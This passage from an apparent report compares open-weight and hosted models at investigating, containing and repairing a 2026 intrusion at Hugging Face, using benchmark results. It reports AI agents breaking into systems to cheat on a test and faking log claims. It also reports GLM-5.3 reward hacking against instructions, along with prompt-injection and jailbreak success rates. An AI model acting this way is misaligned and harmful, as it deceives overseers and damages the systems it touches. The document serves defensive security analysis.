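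No model working only from Hugging Face's data could have found some parts of the attack. The agents first tried to fetch material from Hugging Face on 8 July, a day before the first action in Hugging Face's reconstruction. They shared stolen credentials on a message board inside OpenAI's network. One agent had a public screenshot service open a web page containing a script that queried Hugging Face with a stolen token. The agent then read the answer from the screenshot. Hugging Face's records would have shown the request coming from the screenshot service.

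Hugging Face's reconstruction covers only 9 to 13 July, so it leaves out other, earlier activity. On 26 May, agents in a separate OpenAI run used exposed tokens belonging to six Hugging Face accounts to create a repository, and one agent set up a small relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI found no link between this and the July attack. Hugging Face's systems probably recorded the May activity, but a model couldn't find it without being given those logs.

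OpenAI says that an agent read ten protected rows from a "model evaluation dataset" hosted by Hugging Face, but it doesn't name the dataset. It may be one of the five customer datasets that Hugging Face listed, though the two accounts don't make clear whether it is.

Overall, Hugging Face's early account was right about how the attack worked and roughly how far it went. That is good evidence that a team with a 4-bit open-weight model can reconstruct a large attack well enough to contain it. It doesn't show how much the model contributed, because the staff were unusually skilled, the log was unusually clean, and the intruder had left its keys behind. Nobody has published a count of the model's mistakes, or the result of giving the same log to a hosted model with its safeguards off.

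Such a trial is now possible, since Hugging Face has the log and OpenAI has the transcripts. It would need several models, a team of people working without them on a random sample, and judges who don't know the source of each answer. Published benchmarks already provide part of this comparison on smaller cases.

### Scores on a security investigation

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested GLM-5.2 and 15 other models on BOTS v1, an investigation exercise that Splunk, a maker of log-search software, created to train security teams. The exercise covers a defaced website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company. An agent searches the logs and answers 31 questions worth a total of 10,300 points. After a wrong answer, the agent gets a hint if the question has one, and a correct answer after a hint earns fewer points. Each model attempted every question three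 times.

The researchers also ran the models on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges. The table shows a selection of their results from mid-2026.

| Model | Type | BOTS points | Cybench challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hosted | 93.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first run | Hosted | 91.4% | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Hosted | 88.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 87.1% | 86.3% |
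| GPT-5.6 Sol, second run | Hosted | 78.8% | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | Open-weight | 77.8% | 43.9%* |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Hosted | 75.2% | 29.1%* |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | Open-weight | 73.0% | 86.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 68.2% | 73.5% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | Open-weight | 38.4% | 25.6% |

\* These runs had a lower spending limit.

GLM-5.2 scored about 26 points below Opus 4.8 and also scored below GPT-5.4 Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. It eventually answered 80.6% of the questions correctly, but it often needed a hint, which defenders wouldn't get in a real intrusion. Kimi K3 did much better, scoring within two points of Fable 5. In this test, the gap between these two open-weight models was larger than the gap between Kimi K3 and most of the hosted models.

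BOTS v1 dates from 2017 and its answers are public, so some models may have learned them in training. To check, the researchers gave six hosted models the questions without the logs. Opus 4.8 still earned 50.0% of the points, while Fable 5 earned 14.6% and GPT-5.6 Terra, another of OpenAI's models, earned 18.4%. With the logs, Terra reached 92.1% and Fable 88.4%, so those two must have earned most of their points by investigating. They are fairer to compare with GLM-5.2 than Opus is, and they still finished 20 to 24 percentage points ahead of it. The check didn't cover open-weight models, so memory may have helped them as well.

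The same model's score also changed between runs. Kassianik and colleagues reran three GPT-5.6 models after OpenAI verified their account, and all three scored 12 to 15 points lower on BOTS. The researchers don't attribute the drop to the verification, because OpenAI could have changed other things between the runs. On the second runs, Kimi K3 beat all three models and GLM-5.2 trailed them by 3 to 11 points. A five-point difference on this test is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, but the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus is probably real.

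GLM-5.2's score also may not reflect how well the 4-bit version that Hugging Face ran performs, because the researchers rented the model from hosting companies, which may have served a different build. A defender who wants to know how a particular build performs has to test that build.

### Why hacking contests predict investigation poorly

Cybench is a capture-the-flag test. In each challenge, an agent has to break into a program or solve a puzzle to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Developers often quote such scores as a measure of security skill, but they rank models quite differently from BOTS. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved more Cybench challenges than Opus 4.8 but scored 21 points lower on the BOTS investigation.

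In a capture-the-flag challenge, an agent can usually check whether it has found the flag, so it can keep trying until it does. DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new challenges after more than 800 tool calls (running a command or a search, for example). An agent investigating an attack has no such check, because a plausible wrong answer looks much like a right one. If it has picked the wrong address as the attacker's, it can run another hundred searches without finding the mistake.

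The BOTS results fit this explanation. The strongest models came close to their best score within about 20 tool calls per question. Doubling the budget for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 a question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Over the whole test at the lower budget, DeepSeek made 4,450 calls, or about 48 per attempt, while Opus made 603, or between six and seven per attempt. For a defender with slow hardware, the extra calls would also mean a long wait.

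Refusals also distort contest scores. Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench because it refused every attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused more than 90% of attempts in the first run, so neither score is a good measure of the model's ability. On BOTS, where the logs contain less attack code than a hacking challenge, Fable refused something in only 5 of 93 attempts and Sol refused nothing.

### Harder cases and false alarms

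*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a wider range of evidence, including network traffic, malicious files and copies of a computer's memory. Its test, SIABench, has 229 questions across 25 cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, correctly answering an average of 81.7% of the questions in each case, followed by GPT-5 with 80.7%. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, averaged 49.3%. Meta's Llama 3.1 models scored between 7.0% and 23.3%, depending on size.

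A model can answer most questions correctly and still get few whole cases right. The cases average about nine questions. If a model had an 81.7% chance of answering each one correctly, independently of the others, it would get a whole case right about 16% of the time (0.817^9), or in four cases out of 25. Claude solved eight because its errors tended to fall in the same cases, but it still got at least one answer wrong in the other 17. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved one.

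Early mistakes also cause later failures. An agent that fails to extract a malicious file from network traffic can't answer any question about that file, and Jajodia and colleagues found this to be the leading cause of failure for the strongest models. It seems sensible for a person to check the first few findings of an investigation before the model builds on them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored lower on seven challenges that appeared after their training data ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60.2%, compared with 71.0% on the main test, and GPT-4o scored 36.7%, compared with 57.9%. The new challenges may have been harder, but the models may also have seen some of the older answers in training.

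All of the main SIABench cases involve real attacks. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) also includes harmless activity, in 15 of its 51 scenarios. Models had to judge whether an alert was real and whether an intruder had set up a way to return, moved to another machine, or copied data out. Several models were good at detecting data theft. On the other tasks, they often mistook ordinary activity for an attack, especially if it involved odd file names or many events. On several tasks, smaller models did as well as larger ones or better.

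False alarms matter a great deal in a normal log because most events are harmless. Suppose, using invented figures, that a log has 100,000 harmless events and 100 hostile ones, and a model flags every hostile event but also 1% of the harmless ones. Of the 1,100 events it flags, 1,000 would be false alarms. Hugging Face largely avoided this problem because its main log came from the intruder's own sandbox. A victim without such a log would probably spend much more time ruling out harmless events.

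Anand and colleagues also converted raw logs into short statements of which program did what to which file or address. This shrank one log from about 1.8 million lines to 3,189. Some models did better on every task with the shorter version, though others didn't. Teams that host their own models have particular reason to try this, since a shorter log also takes less time to process.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can follow a trail of evidence. It uses a graph that links related pieces of evidence, such as an account, the machine it signed in to and a file on that machine, across 57 tables of Microsoft security logs. Each question gives the agent one point on the graph and asks for another, so the agent has to find the links between them. Investigators do similar work when they trace a stolen password to its later use.

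Two other tests from 2025 predate GLM-5.2, so they are useful mainly for their design. *CyberSOCEval*, from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, covers malware analysis and reports about attackers. Extended reasoning helped models less on these tasks than it does in coding and mathematics. *DFIR-Metric* combines 700 multiple-choice questions on forensics with 150 practical challenges and 500 disk and memory cases. A model can do well on the multiple-choice part by recalling textbook facts, so a vendor's score on that part alone is a poor guide to how it would handle a real disk.

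### Small models trained for security

Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, released in 2025, is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained further on security texts. It has about 8 billion parameters, so it fits on a single ordinary graphics card. Cisco reported that it matched the much larger Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on some tests of security knowledge.

That is impressive for its size, but those models are weak investigators. On SIABench, Llama 3.1 70B answered 16.5% of the questions in an average case and GPT-4o-mini 32.5%. Llama 3.1 8B, the model Cisco started from, scored 7.0%. On 62.9% of the questions it used up all its turns without reaching an answer, often by repeating the same command. Jajodia and colleagues didn't test Foundation-Sec-8B, and its extra training may help, but knowing more about security doesn't necessarily stop a model from repeating commands.

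Newer small models are better but still not good. GLM 4.7 Flash, a smaller model from the maker of GLM-5.2, earned 38.4% of the BOTS points. Small models are a more reasonable choice for narrow questions with short inputs, such as labelling the type of each command or picking out possible passwords. Other software can select each input so that the model doesn't have to plan the investigation.

### Invented findings

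A model may report an address, a file or a whole event that isn't in the evidence. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that this can lead to a false alarm, an unsafe patch or a wrong account of the incident. Few of the studies it covers measure how often models invent evidence. One study that does tested a system that has to link its claims to evidence, and found a rate of 0.1% on 1,000 alerts. That figure is for the whole system, and the same model could do much worse without the requirement to link its claims to evidence.

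SIABench gives a rougher measure of how often bare models make things up, because it counts every confident wrong answer, including those where the model misread something. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave such answers to 11.5% of the questions and GPT-5 to 14.9%. Among open-weight models, the rate was 43.2% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 42.6% for Llama 3.1 405B. These two rates probably overstate the problem for current open-weight models, which are far more capable.

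Models are especially likely to invent an answer when the evidence is missing. *SherAgent* (2026) includes 25 cases that nobody could solve from the available logs, so the correct response is that the logs are insufficient. The researchers chose these cases because an existing system had reported success anyway, so they make a good test but don't show how often models invent answers in general. A team can build its own version by deleting the crucial entries from an old log and checking whether its model reports that it can't answer.

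Invented indicators of compromise are the easiest errors to catch. Any network address or file fingerprint the model reports should appear in the log or in a payload the team has decoded, so a simple program can search for it. This removes inventions before anyone blocks an innocent company's address. It doesn't catch an address that does appear there but that the model has wrongly called hostile, so a person still has to read the surrounding log entries.

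In the Hugging Face attack, the intruder also made things up. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that the agents filled logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text. An agent might write that it had taken over a machine when it hadn't, and the log would record the false claim. Such a line proves only what the agent wrote, so investigators need the victim's own records to establish what happened on the machine. This is why Hugging Face's matching of the two sets of logs was so valuable.

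### Decoys and long logs

Hugging Face said its analysis agents had separated real damage from decoys. The attacking agents had left benchmark code around the network that looked like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder deep inside a system. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a study of the incident, reports for SANS that the company still rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because responders couldn't tell the benchmark code from real rootkits.

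The two accounts are compatible. The models had sorted actions in a log, whereas the responders had to decide whether a particular file on a particular machine was safe. A wrong guess could have let the intruder back in, so rebuilding the machine was sensible even if the model was probably right. Lee goes further and prefers rebuilding to reconstructing an attack path that the agents may have partly invented. Rebuilding works for containment, but a company also has to tell customers what the intruder reached, which it can't learn from a rebuilt machine.

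Long logs cause a different problem, because a model can read only so much at once. Software often has the model summarise one part of a log before it reads the next. Jajodia and colleagues built this step into their agent. Without it, limits on input length kept GPT-4o from completing 11 of the 25 cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from completing seven. But a summary can drop a detail that becomes important later. If the summary of Thursday's log leaves out a harmless-looking login, the model may not recognise the same account when it appears on Sunday.

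The benchmarks provide little evidence about this risk because their logs are short. The longest scenario in Anand and colleagues' test covers 36 minutes, while the July campaign lasted four and a half days. A team can reduce the risk by using ordinary software to sort events by timestamp and keep a table of every account and password, so the model can look up an old login instead of having to remember it. The team should also check that the clocks on the different machines agree, since a two-minute error can make a theft seem to come after the use of the stolen password.

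### Instructions planted in the evidence

An investigator's model reads text that an adversary wrote, which exposes it to prompt injection. An intruder could name a file "authorised test, leave out of report", or hide a longer instruction in a script. A vulnerable model might then omit the relevant entries. If it also controls tools, it might delete evidence or send a password to an outside address. The agents' tricks in July seem to have targeted filters and simple searches, but a future intruder may well expect a language model to read its files.

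In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported how often such attacks hijacked an agent running on the hosted model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded in 11% of attempts, and a new one designed for that model succeeded in 81%. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

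In September 2025, CAISI found that agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models. These models are now old, so we can't infer from the figures how GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 would behave. The gap probably had more to do with how much each developer had trained its models to resist such instructions than with who held the weights.

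Open weights give an attacker one clear advantage. Someone who knows which model a defender uses can download it and practice attacks on it as often as they like, with no provider watching. Hugging Face has publicly named the model it used. Even an attack that rarely works can succeed through repetition. If each planted instruction had an independent 2% chance of working (an invented rate), an intruder who planted 100 would have an 87% chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.98^100).

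Limiting what the model can do is a more reliable defence than asking it to ignore instructions in the evidence. If it can only read copies of the evidence and has no internet connection, a successful injection can mislead the investigators but can't destroy or leak anything. To catch misleading results, a team can search the log for text that seems to address a reader, or compare findings from two developers' models, as it would to catch bias.

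### The size of the gap

In the July results, the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 scored about 7 and 26 points below Opus 4.8, a hosted model, on investigations. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then, so a defender choosing a model now needs newer scores for both kinds. It's also unclear how much of Opus's lead came from having seen the answers.

Refusals can erase even Opus 4.8's larger lead, the one over GLM-5.2. Its score would fall to GLM-5.2's if it refused about 27% of the BOTS questions (1 − 68.2 ÷ 93.9), and to Kimi K3's at about 7%. These estimates assume that refused questions score zero and that refusals are spread evenly across easy and hard questions. In the actual test, Opus 4.8 refused something in 2 of 93 attempts. But hosted models refused a large part of the work on Hugging Face's logs, which were full of payloads, and a weaker model that could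 process them without refusing was clearly the better tool.

The case for using an open-weight model is strongest where a person or a simple program can quickly check the answer, as with decoding payloads, extracting addresses and listing stolen credentials. A model can also draft a timeline if someone checks the important entries. The evidence is much weaker for letting any model, hosted or open-weight, decide alone that an event was harmless or that an investigation is complete. Even the best model on SIABench got something wrong in 17 of the 25 cases.

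## How well open-weight models do containment and repair

Containment and repair change the systems a company depends on, and some of those changes are hard to reverse. Isolating the wrong machine can take a service offline. Rebuilding a machine too early erases its memory and disk, which may hold the only record of what the intruder did there. Log analysis carries less risk because the model works on a copy, and a person can correct errors in its report before anyone acts on it.

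A partial response can also warn the intruder. In July 2026 the agents at Hugging Face had self-restarting programs on eleven machines, according to noze. Isolating one machine would have left the agents in control of the other ten and shown them that someone was looking. The agents also sent their commands through ordinary public websites, using more than a hundred single-use addresses on one site. Blocking an address would have achieved little, and blocking whole sites might have stopped legitimate work.

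### Analysis and repair at Hugging Face

Some press coverage confused studying the attack with stopping it. The headline of TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2* says the model "contained" OpenAI's rogue model. The headline of Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* describes using it "to battle" the attack. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* is accurate in saying "investigate". Hugging Face's disclosure describes the repairs under one heading and GLM-5.2 under another, where it mentions only log analysis.

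| Job | What Hugging Face did | Reported role of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating machines | The security team cut the agents' network access on 13 July | None |
| Replacing credentials | Staff replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution | It helped list the credentials the agents had touched |
| Rebuilding systems | Staff removed the agents' means of access and rebuilt the compromised machines | None |
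| Fixing the flaws | Staff closed both routes in through datasets and set stricter rules for what may run on the clusters | None |

GLM-5.2's list of credentials probably helped staff decide what to replace during the repair. Engineers may also have used AI coding tools for some of the fixes without the company mentioning it. But no source reports that GLM-5.2 isolated, rebuilt or patched anything, so a claim that it "contained" the attack isn't a good reason for defenders to give a similar model the power to shut down machines.

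### Response agents in a live attack

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested what models do when they have that power. The defending agent gets 15 steps, and at each one it can search logs, read an email or an alert, isolate a machine, block a web domain, reset a user's account or file its final report. Another language model plays the attacker, which sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to a second machine, reads data and tries to copy it out. The attacker can choose between routes at some stages but can't invent new ones, and it keeps advancing unless the defender contains it. The score depends on what the defender does, regardless of what it writes in its report.

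Four models from 2025 each played 40 episodes. One of them, DeepSeek 3.2, is open-weight. The last column of the table is derived from the two before it.

| Model | Type | Episodes with any containment action | Episodes with at least one wrong action | Share of the episodes with action that included a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Hosted | 40 | 33 | 83% |
| Gemini 3 | Hosted | 30 | 23 | 77% |
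| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hosted | 25 | 18 | 72% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | Open-weight | 37 | 26 | 70% |

Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they also isolated healthy machines, blocked harmless domains or reset innocent users. They took 0.43 wrong actions for every right one, so roughly 30% of all containment actions were wrong. The models often acted without checking the evidence first. DeepSeek had the best record of the four, but it had fetched reliable evidence about a machine, domain or user before acting against it only 54% of the time. GPT-5.2 had done so 38% of the time.

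Barnes describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated because it waited until about the eleventh step and took a wrong action in only 45% of episodes. Most of its advantage over DeepSeek comes from the 15 episodes in which it took no containment action. When it did act, it made a mistake about as often as DeepSeek. Doing nothing isn't safe, because the attacker carries on. With 40 episodes per model, a gap of a few percentage points could easily be chance, but these results show no sign that the open-weight model had worse judgement than the hosted ones.

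The test's design may have made the models look rash. The prompt listed every containment tool with examples of how to use it, and the scoring didn't penalise a model for missing the attacker. Barnes also had no human responders to compare with, and an experienced analyst with 15 steps might make mistakes too. Whatever the models' age, a vendor's overall score can hide the error that would worry a customer most. DeepSeek earned the highest overall score of the four despite taking a wrong action in 65% of episodes, because the scoring capped the penalty for wrong actions.

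Every scenario also contained planted text meant to steer the defender. Crude commands rarely worked, but text that fitted its surroundings worked in 15% to 25% of episodes. DeepSeek was at the lower end of that range, but it did worst against complicated multi-step or multilingual text, which worked in 10% of its episodes. An intruder who could do this in a real network might get the defender's agent to shut down a healthy server. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may be more resistant to such hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. That is encouraging for a team that uses it to read attackers' logs, although those other models resisted hijacking poorly.

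There is little evidence from real networks. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review whose authors include NIST researchers, rates the evidence for intrusion detection and response with language models as weak. One vendor reports that 80% of its system's flags over 120 days were correct. In one scenario of another study, automated sorting missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, so a response agent relying on it would not have acted on them.

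### What counts as a working patch

Isolating a machine buys time, but the intruder can return if the flaw remains. A good patch has to build, block the attack and keep the program working. Tests usually combine the last two as a product:

pass = blocks the exploits (1 or 0) × keeps the existing functions (1 or 0)

The attacker's first route into Hugging Face shows why a patch must block more than the recorded attack while keeping the service working. noze explains that the company checked which remote addresses a dataset could load files from, but didn't check paths on the worker's own disk. If a patch rejected only the exact path used in July, it would block the recorded attack but leave every other file exposed. Stopping datasets from loading any files would be secure, but it would break the service. The right patch rejects all local paths that a dataset shouldn't be able to read.

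Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes by human programmers, in which about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely. The tests used to judge AI-written patches may also be too lenient. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) surveys 13 benchmarks and datasets and finds that most have at least one serious pitfall. Its own collection of 112 bugs includes tests by the software's developers, which check whether the program works as intended, as well as whether it crashes.

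*Vul4Py* (2026) ran each patch for 100 Python flaws against an exploit and the program's normal tests, then added a manual check of whether the patches that passed were correct. Claude Sonnet 4, asked for a patch in a single reply, produced five that passed the tests, and GPT-4o produced none. Agents that could run the program, see what failed and revise their patches did far better, at 26 to 150 times the cost per flaw. Defenders therefore gain a lot by giving any model a working copy of the software to test on.

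### Open-weight and hosted models on repair benchmarks

Automated repair predates the current models. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US military research contest that ended in August 2025, AI systems found and patched flaws, including some that the organisers had planted in open-source software. By that October, Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. The contest showed that AI systems could find and patch flaws on their own in prepared targets, but it is little help in comparing today's open-weight models with hosted ones.

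The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash does nearly as well as two OpenAI models on PatchEval, a benchmark of publicly known flaws. Lbath and colleagues report that it fixed 80% of the flaws, against 81% to 84% for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent receives a description of each flaw, so it starts roughly where a victim would after finishing its forensic analysis. But the real fixes are public, so any of these models may have seen them in training.

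*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. It plants new flaws of 185 types in real open-source projects and gives each agent the code and a description of the threats to that code, without saying what the flaw is, where it is or how many places it affects. The agent has an hour and no internet access. The table shows selected results on 250 tasks.

| Model | Type | Passed on a single attempt | Passed at least once in four | Cost per attempt |
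|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Hosted | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hosted | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open-weight | 45.6% | 60.4% | $0.37 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open-weight | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 |

GLM 5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face used, came last of the eleven models tested. It also has the strongest record of any open-weight model in attack tests, so skill at breaking in is a poor guide to skill at repair. DeepSeek did much better at a fraction of the price. The hosted models' scores may be slightly too low, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted refusals as failures. But the open-weight models all ran in the same general-purpose tool, which may have held them back, while Opus and Astra ran in their own makers' coding software.

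Over four attempts, DeepSeek solved about as many tasks at least once as Astra did (184 versus 182), but it solved fewer of them every time (92 versus 138). Retries are cheap with DeepSeek, but they help only if the team can tell which of the four patches is right. The benchmark uses a hidden test to do that, while a victim has to rely on the recorded attack, the program's ordinary tests and its own engineers.

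A team might ask another model to pick the good patches. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark on which a model judge agreed with a careful human reading for 85% of fixes. Suppose the judge is right 85% of the time about good and bad patches alike, and reviews single attempts at the CWE-bench tasks. Of 1,000 patches by GLM 5.3, it would accept 357 of the 420 good ones and 87 of the 580 bad ones, so about 20% of the accepted patches would be bad. With Opus 5.5 the figure would be about 8%, so the same judge's approval is much less reliable when a weaker model writes the patches.

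Results from real software are better, but they mostly concern hosted models. OpenAI reports that customers of its Defense Factory, a repair service for selected partners, rolled back only 0.53% of its fixes. However, customers roll back a fix only after noticing a problem, and an incomplete fix can go unnoticed until the next attack. Lbath and colleagues could only infer from benchmark scores and from PortGPT that unaided patching by open-weight models works on real software. PortGPT is an agent that adapts existing Linux kernel fixes to older versions, and it can run on open-weight models. The kernel's maintainers accepted all the fixes that PortGPT's developers submitted.

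Benchmarks also leave out some of the repairs Hugging Face needed. Besides the overprivileged shared account, the agents exploited a cloud service that gave credentials to ordinary workloads, until Hugging Face blocked that access. Both are configuration faults, and the right fix depends on which other systems in the company rely on the current settings. A model that scores well on source-code benchmarks might still remove a privilege that the nightly backup needs.

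Whoever maintains the flawed software also has to accept the patch. A victim's engineers can review and install a fix to their own code the same day, but a fix to someone else's software has to wait in the maintainers' queue. Aspen Digital, a policy programme, reports that several open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports of AI-found flaws because they couldn't design fixes fast enough. By November 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers had fixed 25% of the flaws that an outside firm had reviewed before Anthropic reported them, and 5% of those Anthropic sent directly. Until a fix arrives, the victim may have to switch off the affected feature.

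### Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3

A model that can do repair work also has to follow instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests of GLM-5.3 that the AI security company Irregular published in October 2026. The model tried 13 simulated attacks, each a chain of dependent steps. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the two sets of scenarios weren't identical.

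Those are attack tests, but repair also depends on completing long chains of steps. Replacing a signing key, for example, means creating the new key, installing it on every service that checks tokens, withdrawing the old one and confirming that nothing has broken. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had earlier found GLM-5.2 strong on self-contained technical tasks and weak on long chains. That fits how Hugging Face used it, since decoding payloads is a self-contained task.

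In one set of tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which can expose a planted flaw by comparison. No rule forbade this, and Irregular had seen hosted models do the same. But it makes the results hard to apply to a victim's private code, which the model has never seen. CWE-bench also plants flaws in public projects, so its scores may be too high for the same reason.

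In a separate set of tests, the researchers told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. It repeatedly reproduced code word for word anyway and used it to get the right answer. Irregular regards this as reward hacking. Z.ai had released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Defenders therefore can't assume that a model will follow instructions because it has been through such an evaluation.

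Breaking a rule about quoting code does no damage in itself, and it doesn't prove that the model would delete a disk it had been told to preserve. But repair offers similar shortcuts, and the model might take them. An agent told to clear an alarm can switch it off, one told to make a failing test pass can delete the test, and one told to restore a service quickly can restore a backup that nobody has checked. Each would look like success to a supervisor who saw only the result. With administrator rights, the agent could do any of these without anyone's help.

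Hosted models can break rules too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's models and broke in to try to cheat on a test. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne mentions at least 20 studies that document deception, hidden failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. It also says that none of these agents was known to have escaped its operators' control, unlike some American agents. Nobody has published rates of rule-breaking for GLM-5.3 and the leading hosted models on the same repair tasks, so a defender can't yet choose between them on that basis.

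Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model obeys restrictions before giving it wider access, and to monitor its reasoning and actions as well as its results. Enforcing restrictions outside the model is also safer. If an agent must not alter the evidence disk, its account should have no permission to write to that disk. The restriction then holds even if the agent ignores its instructions or follows planted ones.

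### Dividing the work between models and people

Whether to let a model isolate a machine by itself depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the machine is really compromised, L the loss if the intruder keeps it, and W the cost of isolating it wrongly. Isolation makes sense when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × W, or:

p > W ÷ (W + L)

Suppose an intruder left in place would cost a company $50,000 (all figures here are invented). Wrongly isolating one of many interchangeable workers might cost $1,000, so isolation is worthwhile if the chance of compromise is above 2%. Wrongly isolating the main customer database might cost $200,000, so the threshold rises to 80%. If a model's containment actions are right about 70% of the time, as in OpenSec, it is good enough to isolate the worker but not the database. A person should decide whether to isolate the database, using the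 model's evidence.

Credentials need a different approach, because replacing one unnecessarily usually does little harm, while missing one can let the intruder back in. The team can replace every credential that a compromised machine held or could reach, and use a model's list of what the intruder stole to look for others. It shouldn't rely on that list alone. Hugging Face took this approach when it replaced credentials as a precaution. People should decide the order of replacement. The agents had a key for making valid identity tokens, so they could have made more if the tokens had been replaced before the key.

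Rebuilding is the step that least needs a model, because ordinary scripts can recreate a machine from a trusted image the same way every time. Before the script runs, someone has to decide whether the team has copied the disk and memory it needs as evidence and is ready to act simultaneously on every machine the intruder controls. A model can help by checking the list of those machines against the logs.

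The evidence best supports having a model write patches and a person approve them. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for this as moderate, and the evidence for having software validate patches automatically as weak. In one programme they cite, maintainers merged 69% of the AI-assisted patches. An open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is good enough to draft several candidates cheaply, test each against the recorded attack and variations on it, and send the ones that pass to an engineer who knows the code.

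Waiting for a person slows containment at night and at weekends, as the July attack showed. A sensible compromise is to approve a short list of reversible actions in advance, such as isolating a single worker or suspending one token, and let the agent take only those while it alerts someone. An hourly limit on these actions would stop a mistaken or hijacked agent from shutting down the whole service before that person can intervene.

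## Misuse, hidden flaws and legal limits of open-weight models

A model that can find and patch a flaw can often write an attack on it too. Once a developer publishes the weights, attackers and defenders both have these abilities, and the developer can't withdraw the weights later. Defenders also have to trust a model whose behaviour nobody can fully predict by reading its weights, and which often comes from a Chinese company. The law may forbid some organisations to use such a model.

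### What GLM-5.3 offers an attacker

Z.ai said on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that these controls included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights.

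In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April because it could do the same. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

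ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a working attack, gives a rough idea of the remaining gap. Baptista and Chen give scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview and probably stronger, so GLM-5.3 may trail Mythos Preview by less than it trails Mythos 5.

CAISI used ExploitBench to compare Kimi K3 with American hosted models whose system-level safeguards were off. That is the right way to measure ability, but a criminal with an ordinary account gets the hosted models with safeguards on. The strongest model that criminal can use without restrictions may well be an open-weight one.

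Fasano and colleagues also tried simple techniques for getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards. These worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. Even at 64%, an attacker who tried twice would succeed about 87% of the time (1 − 0.36²) if the attempts were independent. Safeguards this easy to bypass are also convenient for a forensic team, which wants the model to read attack code.

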